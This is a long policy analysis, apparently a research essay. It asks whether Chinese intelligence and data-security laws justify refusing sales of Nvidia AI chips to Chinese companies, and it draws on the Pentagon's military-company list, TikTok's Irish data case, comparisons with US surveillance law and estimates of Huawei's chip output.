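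Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that the H20's main buyers were "nominally civilian" but that it fully expected the PLA to use the chips, citing military-civil fusion. The group also objected that making the H20 used scarce manufacturing resources that could have gone to chips for American developers. This second objection does not depend on Chinese law and would apply to a sale to any rival, so even a complete rebuttal of the legal argument would not settle whether to sell.

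### How officials and Anthropic have used the legal argument

The legal argument predates the chip controls. In December 2020 the US Department of Homeland Security prepared an advisory on the risks of using data services and equipment from companies linked to China, which Axios' *Scoop* (2020) reported shortly before its release. In a passage that Cory quotes, the department wrote that Chinese firms with data centres at home or abroad might have to "secretly share data with the PRC government or other entities upon request", even where local law forbade it.

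The department's list of what companies might have to hand over included encryption keys and "logical access" as well as data, according to the Insights Association's *DHS Warning Data Security Risks for Insights Businesses in Dealing with China*. Logical access means being able to log in to a system and use it, and a person with enough of it can run programs on someone else's server. This is the closest the advisory's quoted wording comes to a claim about computing power. But the department was warning American customers about where to keep their information, nearly two years before the first chip rule, and was not considering whether to sell hardware to the companies.

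Moolenaar applied the argument to Alibaba in November 2025, after the Financial Times reported on a White House memo about the company's alleged help to the PLA. He said that Chinese companies are subject to Chinese law anywhere in the world and that Alibaba "has no choice" about giving up customers' data and security flaws (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2025). He said the company would face serious consequences if it refused, "just like Jack Ma did".

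Ma, Alibaba's best-known founder, criticised China's financial regulators in October 2020. Within days the authorities halted what would have been the largest share sale in history, by Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group. The example supports Moolenaar's case because it shows that the Party can damage a company in ways the data laws do not mention, even though the fines for refusing a data request are trivial for Alibaba. It is weaker evidence about data requests, because Ma's offence was criticising regulators, not refusing to hand over records.

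Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, used similar reasoning to limit its own sales in September 2025. Its terms already barred customers in China, but Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places such as China, wherever it operates. According to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025), this was the first time a major American AI company had publicly barred customers because of who owned them.

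Anthropic's stated reason was that legal requirements can compel Chinese-controlled firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that these requirements are hard to resist regardless of what the firms' employees would prefer. Anthropic makes the argument about compulsion carefully, without accusing any particular company. It also wrote that these firms could use its services to build applications that eventually serve military and intelligence agencies. Its policy covers access to AI models, but a chip buyer with the same owners would be under the same legal pressure.

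Anthropic also has a commercial interest. It competes with Alibaba and DeepSeek, and it said openly that Chinese firms might use its models for distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and then compete with American companies. In the same announcement, it called for strong export controls, which would slow those competitors. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already campaigned for technology restrictions on China.

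TRT World reported that the policy could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. A company that gives up that much probably takes the security concern seriously, but it may also expect to benefit if its rivals are weaker. Neither motive affects whether the company's reading of Chinese law is right.

### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion addresses a weakness in how China equips its armed forces. Large state-owned groups build most of the weapons, while private companies do much of the best work in AI, drones and electronics. President Xi Jinping raised fusion to a national strategy in the mid-2010s, and since 2017 he has headed the Party commission that oversees it. The policy is meant to let the military use commercial technology and help companies profit from military research.

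Much of military-civil fusion works through incentives. According to DLA Piper's *DoD updates and expands list of Chinese military companies operating in US* (2026), the Pentagon's reasons for labelling companies as contributors to fusion include receiving state support through research programmes linked to military planning, being based in special fusion zones, holding licences for military production, and winning the government's "Little Giant" or "Single Champion" awards for manufacturers. These offer companies money, status or permission to do defence work. A government that could get whatever it wanted by issuing orders would have less need for such incentives, though it could still use both.

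American advocates of refusal usually describe fusion as more complete than this. Cory told the commission that it creates "systematic pathways" from commercial capability to military and intelligence uses, and Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that the PLA quickly adapts commercial tools. But Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, two American specialists on Chinese military technology, argued in a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security that American officials often treated fusion as already achieved when it was still an ambition. They wrote that China was pursuing fusion partly because its defence industry and commercial firms had worked together so poorly.

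That assessment is more than five years old, and the PLA's interest in commercial AI has grown since. If fusion is still uneven, Pottinger's claim that civilian and military use cannot be separated is too sweeping, because some companies will have close military ties and others hardly any. But an American licensing officer would still have to work out which kind the applicant was, and a closed system makes that difficult.

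### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

The US Department of Defense publishes a list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. It is called the 1260H list after the section of the 2021 defence act that requires it. A company can qualify if the PLA or certain other state bodies own it, control it or are affiliated with it, or if it contributes to China's defence industry through military-civil fusion.

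On 13 February 2026 the department posted an update that dropped two Chinese memory-chip makers, ChangXin Memory Technologies and Yangtze Memory Technologies, and withdrew it within minutes. Bloomberg later reported that a senior White House official had called the Pentagon to complain, according to Mint. National security officials had feared that removing the two firms before a Trump-Xi meeting would suggest that Washington no longer considered them a threat.

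The department released the final version on 8 June with both chipmakers restored. It has 188 names, up from 134 in 2025, according to the Takshashila Institution's *An Updated 1260H List*. The additions include Alibaba, Baidu and the electric-car maker BYD. Tencent has been on the list since 2025. Moolenaar called the new designations a warning to American businesses and to every level of government, according to FDD's *Updated Pentagon List Targets China’s Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026).

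It was also the first final version to include a reason for each company. The reasons, in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), are very short:

| Company | Pentagon's stated ground |
|---|---|
| Alibaba, Baidu | Indirect affiliation with the commission that oversees state-owned companies (SASAC); affiliation with the industry ministry (MIIT) |
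| BYD | Direct and indirect affiliation with SASAC; affiliation with MIIT; residence in or affiliation with a fusion zone |
| Tencent | Indirect affiliation with the PLA |
| Qihoo 360, a security software company | Affiliation with MIIT and the Ministry of State Security |
| COSCO Shipping | State ownership; officially acts on behalf of the PLA; state assistance linked to military planning |

The department cites ownership, affiliation, state assistance, fusion zones and military licences as grounds, and does not mention the National Intelligence Law or the Data Security Law anywhere in the notice. If being subject to those laws were sufficient grounds, every Chinese company operating in the United States would qualify. ByteDance and DeepSeek are subject to the same laws as Alibaba but are not on the list. The designations are therefore poor evidence that Chinese law puts every company within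 the military's reach.

They are also uneven as evidence of military ties. Acting officially for the PLA is a specific allegation, but the notice does not explain what Alibaba's "affiliation" with MIIT consists of. MIIT regulates technology and industry across China. Alibaba sued the department in June, arguing that "A regulator is not an affiliate", according to WTOP News' *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (2026). The company said that American companies in China must comply with the ministry too, and that Alibaba has no relationship with SASAC and holds no military licence.

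Hindustan Times' *Alibaba sues the US, seeking removal from Pentagon’s blacklist* reported that Baidu and BYD also rejected the Pentagon's assessment, and that Baidu said it would use every available option to get off the list. John McEntee, a former Trump official who lobbies for Tencent, said that by the same logic Ford and General Motors would be American military companies. These objections are fairly strong against a listing based on affiliation, but they do not answer the argument that the Chinese state can compel companies to cooperate, because a company with no military ties could still receive a secret demand later.

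A listing restricts a company's Pentagon contracts and, from 2027, Pentagon purchases of its products through third parties, but it does not stop the company from buying chips. Exporters have to be more careful, since a listing may raise the risk that a sale breaks separate rules on military end users, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). But Reuters reported that Washington has approved both Alibaba and Tencent to buy H200s, so two parts of the government have judged them very differently.

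American courts have mostly questioned the Pentagon's procedures. *Hesai Deprived Due Process Over DOD List, DC Circ. Says* (Clough, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals court found that the department had denied due process to Hesai, a maker of laser sensors, but left the company on the list. The same court sent back the case of the drone maker DJI because the department had never publicly explained how DJI contributes to China's defence industry, according to a Chinese state media report cited in *US court orders review of Pentagon decision to blacklist Chinese drone maker* (Mahmud, 2026). The June notice now gives reasons for listing DJI, including a "Single Champion" award.

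Alibaba won a preliminary injunction on 26 October, but only against a rule that penalised Pentagon contractors for sharing lobbyists with the company, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. Fakti.bg's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon* reported that the judge declined to overturn Alibaba's listing on the Pentagon's blacklist before examining the evidence the Pentagon had relied on.

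## Whether the law compels what its critics say

People who argue for refusing sales assume that a Chinese company has to help the state's intelligence agencies when they ask. Lawyers have argued about this since 2017, mostly over TikTok and the telecommunications equipment maker Huawei, and hardly ever over chips. They disagree about what Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law requires and how far it applies outside China. Some also think its wording makes little difference.

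### The official reading and Huawei's legal opinion

Chinese officials do not deny the duty. In March 2019, when the United States was urging its allies to keep Huawei out of their mobile networks, the vice foreign minister Zhang Yesui said that organisations and citizens had to assist intelligence work. But he added that China "asks companies to strictly abide by local laws" abroad, the Financial Times reported. *In the matter of TikTok Technology Limited* (2025), a decision by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, quotes a more specific promise by the Chinese government that it "has not asked and will not ask" companies for data stored in other countries "by installing 'backdoors' or by violating local laws". A backdoor is a hidden way into a system.

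The state could keep that promise and still ask for data stored abroad. If engineers in Hangzhou can already log in to a server in Singapore, and Singaporean law does not forbid them to pass on what they find, the request would require neither a backdoor nor a breach of local law. Zhang's assurance is also only a statement of policy, which the government can change without amending a statute.

Gu Bin, a law scholar at Beijing Foreign Studies University, defended the law in the Financial Times. He argued that intelligence work must be defensive and that Article 7 does not authorise pre-emptive spying. Girard's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019), a hostile reply, reports that he called Article 7 "often misunderstood" and treats his piece as part of a Communist Party effort to defend the law in foreign media.

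The law's text partly supports Gu, since Article 11 covers only foreign-linked acts that endanger China. But Article 10 lets the agencies use the means they need at home and abroad, and the purpose stated in Article 2 is broader. That purpose could cover learning another government's position before tariff talks, because Article 2 does not require that government to have harmed China first.

Huawei's legal opinion is narrower than Gu's argument. Huawei commissioned it from Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, and submitted it in 2018 to the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator, which was considering whether to stop subsidising purchases of Huawei's equipment. Zhong Lun's lawyers argued that no Chinese law authorised the government to make an equipment manufacturer plant backdoors, and that the National Intelligence Law had no jurisdiction over Huawei's subsidiaries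 and employees outside China.

The argument about manufacturers would not help a company like Alibaba, which runs networks and online services. The Cybersecurity Law and the Counter-Terrorism Law require Alibaba to provide technical support, whether or not they require the same of companies that only make equipment.

Critics also questioned how independent the advice was. *Lawfare by proxy*, published by the Czech China research project Sinopsis, pointed out that Zhong Lun's managing partner was also a deputy Party secretary. Huawei had asked the London law firm Clifford Chance to review Zhong Lun's opinion, and a Huawei executive in Poland then referred to "independent legal opinions". But according to Sinopsis, Clifford Chance's review contains a disclaimer that nobody should treat it as a legal opinion on Chinese law. The managing partner's Party post does not make Zhong Lun's reading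 wrong, but it is hard to imagine the firm publishing the opposite conclusion while he holds it.

### The broad reading

Murray Scot Tanner, an American specialist on Chinese policing and internal security, took the opposite view within weeks of the law's adoption. He argued in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017) that the drafters were shifting people's legal duties from "defense" to "offense". The older Counter-Espionage Law mainly required citizens and companies to prevent spying against China, while the new law repeatedly obliged them to help with China's own intelligence work.

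Tanner did not think the search powers were new, since officers could already enter premises and inspect records under the Counter-Espionage Law. He was more concerned about what the new law left out. The law does not define "intelligence", and no article lets a person or company refuse a request. It punishes "obstruction" without distinguishing it from a failure to help, so an officer could treat a polite refusal as an offence. Tanner also translated the ambiguous verb in Article 14 as "demand".

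These gaps in the statute are real, but they do not establish that the state has the power in question. Articles 8 and 19 refer to human rights and legitimate interests, and a court that took them seriously could read "obstruction" narrowly. Tanner expected officials to clarify some of the terms in implementing rules but warned that they might keep those rules secret.

The law's drafting history is ambiguous too. The May 2017 draft listed those who had to help, including "enterprises", while the final text refers only to "organisations" and citizens. Tanner saw the change as a concession but doubted it would give companies much relief. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling thought the drafters had replaced a list with a catch-all term. The firm's reading is more convincing, because a company is an organisation in ordinary usage, and TikTok's lawyers later treated the law as relevant to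 its Chinese affiliates.

Mannheimer Swartling's *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019) concludes that the law covers every company established in China, including the subsidiaries of foreign groups, but not those groups' parent companies abroad. The law could cover an entire group if its headquarters are in China.

The firm gave three reasons why a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary might have to comply:

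- The law sets no geographical limit, unlike the Cybersecurity Law, and international law sometimes lets a state regulate the foreign subsidiaries of its own companies.
- Chinese citizens remain subject to the law when they work abroad, and some of them may be directors or security staff of the subsidiary.
- The parent company can give the subsidiary orders or replace its managers.

The third reason is the strongest because it does not require any claim that Chinese law applies abroad.

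Mannheimer Swartling read an English translation of the law literally and applied principles of international law to it. The firm did not interpret the law as part of the Chinese legal system or examine what the law requires companies to do, and it stated that its report was not a formal legal opinion. The report is therefore useful on whether the law could cover a subsidiary in Malaysia, but it is not evidence that a company must hand over a customer's files, let alone lend anyone its computers.

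American officials read the laws broadly but word their claims cautiously. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, a US government body that warns companies about foreign spying, wrote that China's recent security laws give the state wider legal grounds to obtain data held by American firms in China. It added that the laws "may" compel those firms' Chinese employees to help with intelligence efforts.

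*How China's Intelligence Law Backfired*, a 2024 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, describes Article 7 as an announcement that China would compel its citizens and companies to steal secrets from the rest of the world. Article 7 does not mention theft or tell anyone to collect anything. It requires people to support the intelligence agencies' work, which could include stealing secrets if an agency asked them to. The opinion piece's claim therefore depends on how the agencies use the law, which cannot be established from the law's wording.

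### Whether a company could refuse

Donald Clarke, a scholar of Chinese law at George Washington University, thought Huawei's lawyers had answered the wrong question. In a March 2019 paper, he argued that whether a Chinese company could refuse a demand from its government matters more than what the statutes say. In a post quoted in *Huawei - Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call*, he wrote that he did not find Zhong Lun's analysis convincing. According to Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*, he had also seen Clifford Chance's review and said it generally agreed with Zhong Lun.

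Tanner noted that Chinese regulations from 2016 punish lawyers for statements or actions that officials consider a threat to national security. An American company can hire a lawyer to attack the government's position in public, but a Chinese company that wanted to refuse a government demand might struggle to find one, even if its reading of the statute was better than the government's.

Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania, another American specialist on Chinese law, submitted a statement that, by Clarke's own account, largely supported Huawei's position. The best reason to take the statutes seriously is probably that they affect what officials do in ordinary cases. An official who wants to fine a company still needs a legal article that allows it, and Beijing has commercial reasons to avoid having its exporters seen as part of the Ministry of State Security. Both make junior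 officials less likely to demand whatever they like, but neither would protect a company much if the leadership badly wanted something from it.

Jeremy Daum, the American lawyer who founded China Law Translate, combined parts of both positions in 2024. He doubted that the drafters of Article 7 meant to make companies actively gather or share information. He pointed out that the article has no means of enforcement, since the law punishes only those who obstruct intelligence work. He also noted that intelligence work must comply with other laws, which may include the privacy statute. He considered Article 11 the best guide to what "intelligence" means. But he thought that China could conduct espionage without Article 7, and that a company would find it hard to resist a direct request from the police or a security agency.

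The Data Security Law weakens Daum's point about enforcement because it lets the authorities fine a company for refusing to hand over data, without showing that the company obstructed anyone. A state security officer who wants a customer's records can therefore use that law instead of Article 7.

Much of Daum's argument still holds. The fine applies to data that a company already has, so it does not require the company to collect intelligence. A cloud company that declined to lend its servers to an army unit would face no fine under the Data Security Law. The wording of the statutes is thus weakest at compelling the kind of help that most worries opponents of chip sales.

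There is also good evidence that the state's power over companies is older than the National Intelligence Law. A paper published by the Government of Canada describes the law as codifying existing practice while adding significant new principles. *China's new intelligence law codifies espionage* (2017), a brief by the consultancy Oxford Analytica, calls the law partly an effort to catch up with structures that other countries built decades ago. In 2012, five years before Article 7 existed, the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that Chinese law appeared to oblige Huawei and its competitor ZTE to cooperate with any government request to use their systems. The committee did not find that either company had breached American security.

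### How the Irish regulator judged the law

Ireland's privacy regulator had to take a position on these laws because TikTok has its European headquarters in Dublin. European Union law allows a company to send personal data to another country only if the data will be protected there to a standard "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The European Commission can approve a country as meeting that standard, but it has never approved China. TikTok therefore relied on standard contracts and its own security measures, and it had to show that these met the standard despite Chinese law.

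In September 2021, the Data Protection Commission began an inquiry into remote access to European TikTok users' data. TikTok said it stored the data in Singapore and the United States, and that employees of its owner, ByteDance, viewed some of it from China. The inquiry covered access between July 2020 and May 2023.

TikTok's own account of Chinese law, prepared by a leading Chinese law firm, was surprisingly critical. The lawyers acknowledged that no judge or other independent body reviews data requests in advance, that the authorities tend not to publish their criteria for approval, and that the person concerned may never find out. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and data regulator, does not supervise the national security agencies. TikTok replied that EU privacy law also excludes national security, but the European regulator gave this little weight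 because the EU's highest court requires companies to consider the security laws of the country receiving the data.

On the National Intelligence Law, the lawyers came close to Daum's view. They conceded that the law does not clearly define "support, assist and cooperate", but thought the phrase, properly interpreted, did not appear to require organisations to provide personal information. They reached the same conclusion about "technical support" in the Cybersecurity Law. They relied on the principle that officials may act only as the law permits, an assumption Clarke rejects.

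TikTok's main defence was that Chinese authorities cannot lawfully compel anyone in China to provide data stored outside the country. In a later submission, it distinguished the power to judge a matter from the power to force someone to act. It said that some Chinese laws cover crimes committed abroad, but none lets officials compel the disclosure of data held there, so they would have to ask the other government for legal assistance. The Chinese professor Ke Xu and the law firm Clifford Chance told the regulator that they knew of no case in which Chinese authorities had compelled such a disclosure.

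This contradicts the Swedish firm Mannheimer Swartling, which thought that a law could cover a Chinese group's foreign subsidiaries if it stated no geographical limit. TikTok's lawyers thought that a Chinese law applies only within China unless it expressly goes further. Their reading has the advantage of starting from Chinese legal principles, which Mannheimer Swartling deliberately left aside. But the regulator complained in its preliminary findings that TikTok had cited no legal authority on the situation at issue, where people inside China use a network to reach data abroad.

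In April 2025 the regulator decided against TikTok. Its summary of the decision, Data Protection Commission (2025), notes that when an employee in China opened a record, a computer in China processed it, wherever the server was. It states that TikTok had failed to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" that the data had equivalent protection. The regulator fined TikTok €485 million for this failure and €45 million for not telling users about the transfers, and ordered it to suspend them. No other European regulator objected.

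That same month, TikTok told the regulator that some European data had been stored on servers in China, and that it had given the inquiry inaccurate information. By TikTok's own reading of the law, Chinese authorities could have demanded that data. The regulator opened a separate inquiry into that storage in July 2025.

The decision supports the critics less than the size of the fine suggests. The regulator did not find that China had obtained any European data, and it did not rule that Article 7 obliges companies to hand data over. The burden of proof was on TikTok. The regulator gave TikTok's account of Chinese law more weight than a study written for European regulators, and then held against TikTok the defects that its own lawyers had admitted.

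The Irish High Court confirmed this approach on 3 June 2026. According to *The TikTok Decision* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, the court held that a regulator need only find a shortcoming in the company's assessment and does not have to examine foreign law independently. The court upheld both findings of breach but found that the regulator was wrong to refuse a third expert opinion on Chinese law. It cancelled the orders on data transfers and told the regulator to reconsider them.

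TikTok had been able to continue the transfers in the meantime. RTÉ reported that the High Court paused the ban in November 2025 because it thought the risk to users was limited and temporary, and that the Supreme Court agreed in April 2026. After the June judgment, the regulator began to reconsider the ban, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026). The article also reported TikTok's statement that it had never received a Chinese request for European users' data.

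The fine is still in dispute. According to Digital Policy Alert's *High Court granted TikTok leave to challenge EUR 530 million GDPR fine*, the Irish High Court asked the EU's highest court four questions about the EU's rules on fines on 29 July. The Irish court will decide the appeal after it receives the answers.

### The comparison with American law

A common reply to the critics is that the United States also compels its companies to hand over data. In 2013 American prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused, and a federal appeals court ruled in its favor in 2016. Two years later Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to produce data under their control wherever they store it. The act is more explicit about data abroad than any of the Chinese provisions on access.

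Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is closer to intelligence work. The provision, enacted in 2008, lets the government make American communications companies help it collect the messages of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the general procedures for up to a year at a time but does not approve each target, and most of its work is secret.

American penalties can be heavier too. Yahoo challenged orders under the law that preceded Section 702 in the special court. It lost in 2008, and the government threatened to fine it $250,000 a day if it did not comply. The largest fine for refusing a request under China's Data Security Law is about $74,000 in total.

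Both states can compel a company, so those who defend the distinction point to courts and disclosure. Microsoft won its case, and Congress had to change the law in public to get around the judgment. Yahoo lost, but a court heard its challenge, and the documents became public in 2014. Tanner made a similar comparison in 2017. American companies have sued over National Security Letters, which are FBI demands for records that usually come with a secrecy order, while China's National Intelligence Law contains no procedure for suspending an improper demand or suing over it.

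Disclosure is also harder in China because its secrecy rules are broad. *Kinas underrättelselag* (2025), a paper from Sweden's national centre for research on China (NKK), describes a recent category of "work secrets", which covers information that is not a state secret but could cause harm if leaked. An employee who wanted to reveal a request from the authorities would struggle to know what was safe to say.

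American safeguards protect Americans much better than they protect foreigners. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an agreement on sending data to the United States, partly because of Section 702. The Irish regulator later applied that judgment to TikTok's transfers to China. Washington responded by creating a body to hear Europeans' complaints, and the European Commission approved a new arrangement in 2023. A European company can therefore reasonably distrust both governments, though it has more ways to complain about the American one.

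The comparison matters less for chip sales than for privacy. American officials want to keep computing power from the PLA, which is a separate concern from whether Chinese law treats customers fairly. If the Netherlands had a law identical to Article 7, the United States would probably still allow chip sales to it, because the Netherlands is an ally. The comparison does explain why Beijing is suspicious of American technology. Each government suspects that the other can use companies based in its own country, and both could be right. In July 2025, the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, which Nvidia denied existed.

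### What this settles for chip sales

Much of the dispute over Huawei and TikTok concerns data outside China, but a licensed H200 would normally be in China. If Alibaba puts the chips in a data centre in Hangzhou, TikTok's argument about territory does not apply, because the Chinese police can reach the machines, the models and the engineers. The argument matters more for chips that Chinese companies own or rent in countries such as Malaysia. Even there, the state could pressure the parent company or engineers who log in from China.

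Article 7 has some value as evidence, since a government that writes a general duty of support into law presumably expects support. The duty also makes it harder for a manager to tell an intelligence officer that he has no right to ask. But if Clarke and Daum are right, the state could press a company just as hard without the article, so repealing it would give an American licensing officer little reason to feel safer.

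Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law applies equally to Alibaba, a small restaurant and Nvidia's own subsidiary in Shanghai, so quoting it does not show that a particular sale would help the PLA. A legal opinion that a company may refuse a state request would not remove the risk unless the company could refuse in practice. To judge the risk, a licensing officer would need to know how often the state makes such requests, how companies respond, and whether a military body that wanted computing power would go to a commercial company at all.

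## The case for selling, and what a refusal would deny China

Nvidia and the officials who approved its H200 sales argue that Chinese law makes little practical difference, and they seldom dispute what it requires. Jensen Huang has argued that the PLA would not rely on American chips, that China already has enough of its own chips for military purposes, and that sales keep Chinese developers working with American technology.

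Someone who believes this can accept everything the critics say about Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law. Even if a general could secretly order Alibaba to lend him a thousand H200s, with no court to stop him, the order would gain him little if his own data centre were already full of Huawei chips. The disagreement is then about how many chips China has, how good they are and who gets them.

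### The sellers' argument

According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*, Huang told a Stanford class that China's military would avoid American AI technology, much as the Pentagon avoids Chinese systems. The comparison makes sense for a missile or a command network, where a hidden off switch could lose a battle. It is weaker for a research laboratory, which can run a server with no outside connection and replace it if it fails. Procurement records also show that distrust has not stopped some Chinese military bodies from repeatedly seeking Nvidia chips.

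Huang said in May 2026 that China "obviously has all the chips they need" and had "more than ample" technology for national security (Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*). An Nvidia spokesperson made a narrower claim in July, that China has "millions of domestic chips, more than enough for every military use" (quoted in The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA*, 2026). The spokesperson's claim is much easier to defend, because China's military could have enough chips even if its internet companies are short of them.

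One argument for selling is that it keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts that roughly half of the world's AI researchers were in China, and that supporting their work would "help make the American tech stack the global standard" (Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025)). The "stack" is the chips and the software that runs on them. Programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, have to be adapted to run well on Huawei's chips, so the more of them engineers have written, the more work it takes to switch.

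Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration had reversed its ban on the H20 so that China would still be "addicted" to American technology, Quartz reported. Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied in January 2026 that this cannot work, because China is determined to build its own chip industry "one way or another" and American chips would only give it a boost in the meantime. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) quotes his reply alongside the view of Nvidia's Huang that a ban would speed up that industry's growth. Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome, and Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion.

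The claims about dependence and military distrust are hard to reconcile. Dependence would give Washington leverage over the PLA only if the PLA ran on American chips, which Huang says it will not do. If he is right, dependence might still earn American companies money and influence over technical standards, but it would not restrain the PLA.

Huang has recently been more guarded. When House members questioned him for nearly 12 hours on 1 December, he no longer sounded certain that China was not using American chips to train its weapons, and he mostly answered that he did not recall or did not know (CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*). Two days later he told senators that China, like every other global power, "wants access to the most sophisticated AI chips" (KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren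 accused him of having lied about the military risk (Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). His claims are therefore less credible than they were, but other people have counted the chips.

### How many chips China makes

Somala and Bye estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026) that Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, will make about 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. To compare chips of different speeds, they convert each one into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. The H100 dates from 2022 and is as fast as the H200, though it has less memory. Huawei's output would be about 880,000 H100-equivalents, against 23 million for Nvidia, according to the full report by the research group Epoch AI.

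Huawei is limited most by its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Chinese factories make little of it. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year use foreign HBM that the company stockpiled or smuggled, and that the stockpile will probably run out this year. Another 750,000 use slower memory, which is adequate for processing a user's prompt but poorly suited to generating the answer. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

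| Chip | Peak speed on 8-bit numbers (quadrillion operations per second) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | About 2 | 141 | 4.8 | Late 2023 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1 | 128 | 1.6 | Early 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1 | 144 | 4.0 | Late 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | 2 | 288 | 9.6 | Early 2027 (planned) |

The Huawei figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. That article lists the H200 at twice the speed in this table because it assumes a shortcut that skips zeros in the calculation, so its H200 figure is not comparable with Huawei's. Without that shortcut, the 960DT would match the H200's speed and have twice its memory. It would still need scarce HBM, and its real performance would probably fall short of these figures because Huawei's software is less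 mature than Nvidia's.

Alibaba's chips are harder to judge. In September its chief executive called the new Zhenwu V900 the "most powerful" AI chip in China, CNA reported, but that claim is about speed and doesn't indicate how many Alibaba can make. A smaller Chinese company, Iluvatar CoreX, has published results in which its Tiangai 300 beats the H200 on selected measures (DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026)), but these are weak evidence because the company chose the tests itself.

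Prices are better evidence, and they contradict Huang's broad claim. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about US$900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Sellers could not ask that much if Chinese companies had all the chips they needed. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in September that the company could not satisfy demand even in China and had no plan for a full expansion abroad, although Huang had described Huawei four months earlier as exporting to the rest of the world.

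The narrower claim about military use is better supported. Nvidia's "millions of domestic chips" is about right. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei alone will have made about 2.3 million in 2025 and 2026, although many contain foreign parts. One per cent of Huawei's 2026 output would be 15,000 chips, which together would match the peak speed of 8,800 H200s. If they ran as efficiently as Nvidia's chips, they could train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens in about 20 days. The state could reserve that share for the armed forces without taking much from commercial buyers.

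American think tanks usually compare Huawei's output with Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, for example, calculates that even on generous assumptions Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This gap is a good reason to doubt that Huawei could soon replace Nvidia for China's whole economy. But it is little help in judging whether the PLA has enough computing power, because the PLA does not need as much as Nvidia sells worldwide.

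Gregory Allen, a technology analyst who helped develop AI weapons at the Pentagon, thinks American chips matter to the PLA. He said they had reached Chinese military research organisations and were particularly valuable because China finds them so hard to reproduce (NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026)). A US congressional commission also concluded in November that the PLA wants Nvidia's best chips and that export controls keep it behind (Stan, *US report* (2026)). A laboratory might want Nvidia's chips even if Huawei's were plentiful, because most published AI software runs on Nvidia's with little adaptation. Losing them would delay the laboratory's work, but it could probably still do much of it.

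A sale could also help the PLA indirectly. Every H200 that Alibaba buys may free a Huawei chip for another customer, possibly a military one. This matters only if the PLA currently has to wait for Huawei chips. If it is already first in the queue, the freed chip goes to another company.

### Beijing's limits on buying Nvidia chips

Chinese companies have tried to buy Nvidia's chips, and their government has repeatedly stopped them. Lutnick overlooked this conflict when he spoke about addiction as if China were a single customer.

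The CAC, China's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20 on 31 July 2025, the same month that Washington promised to allow sales again. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and statements by American experts that tracking and remote shutdown were already feasible (Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025)). A tracking function that helped Washington find diverted chips would thus also give Beijing a reason to block imports of chips that had it. Jost Wübbeke of the consultancy Sinolytics also suggested an industrial motive, saying that Beijing was promoting Huawei's 910C chip and that H20 imports might tempt cloud companies away from it (Catterall, 2025, *China summons chip giant Nvidia over alleged security risks*).

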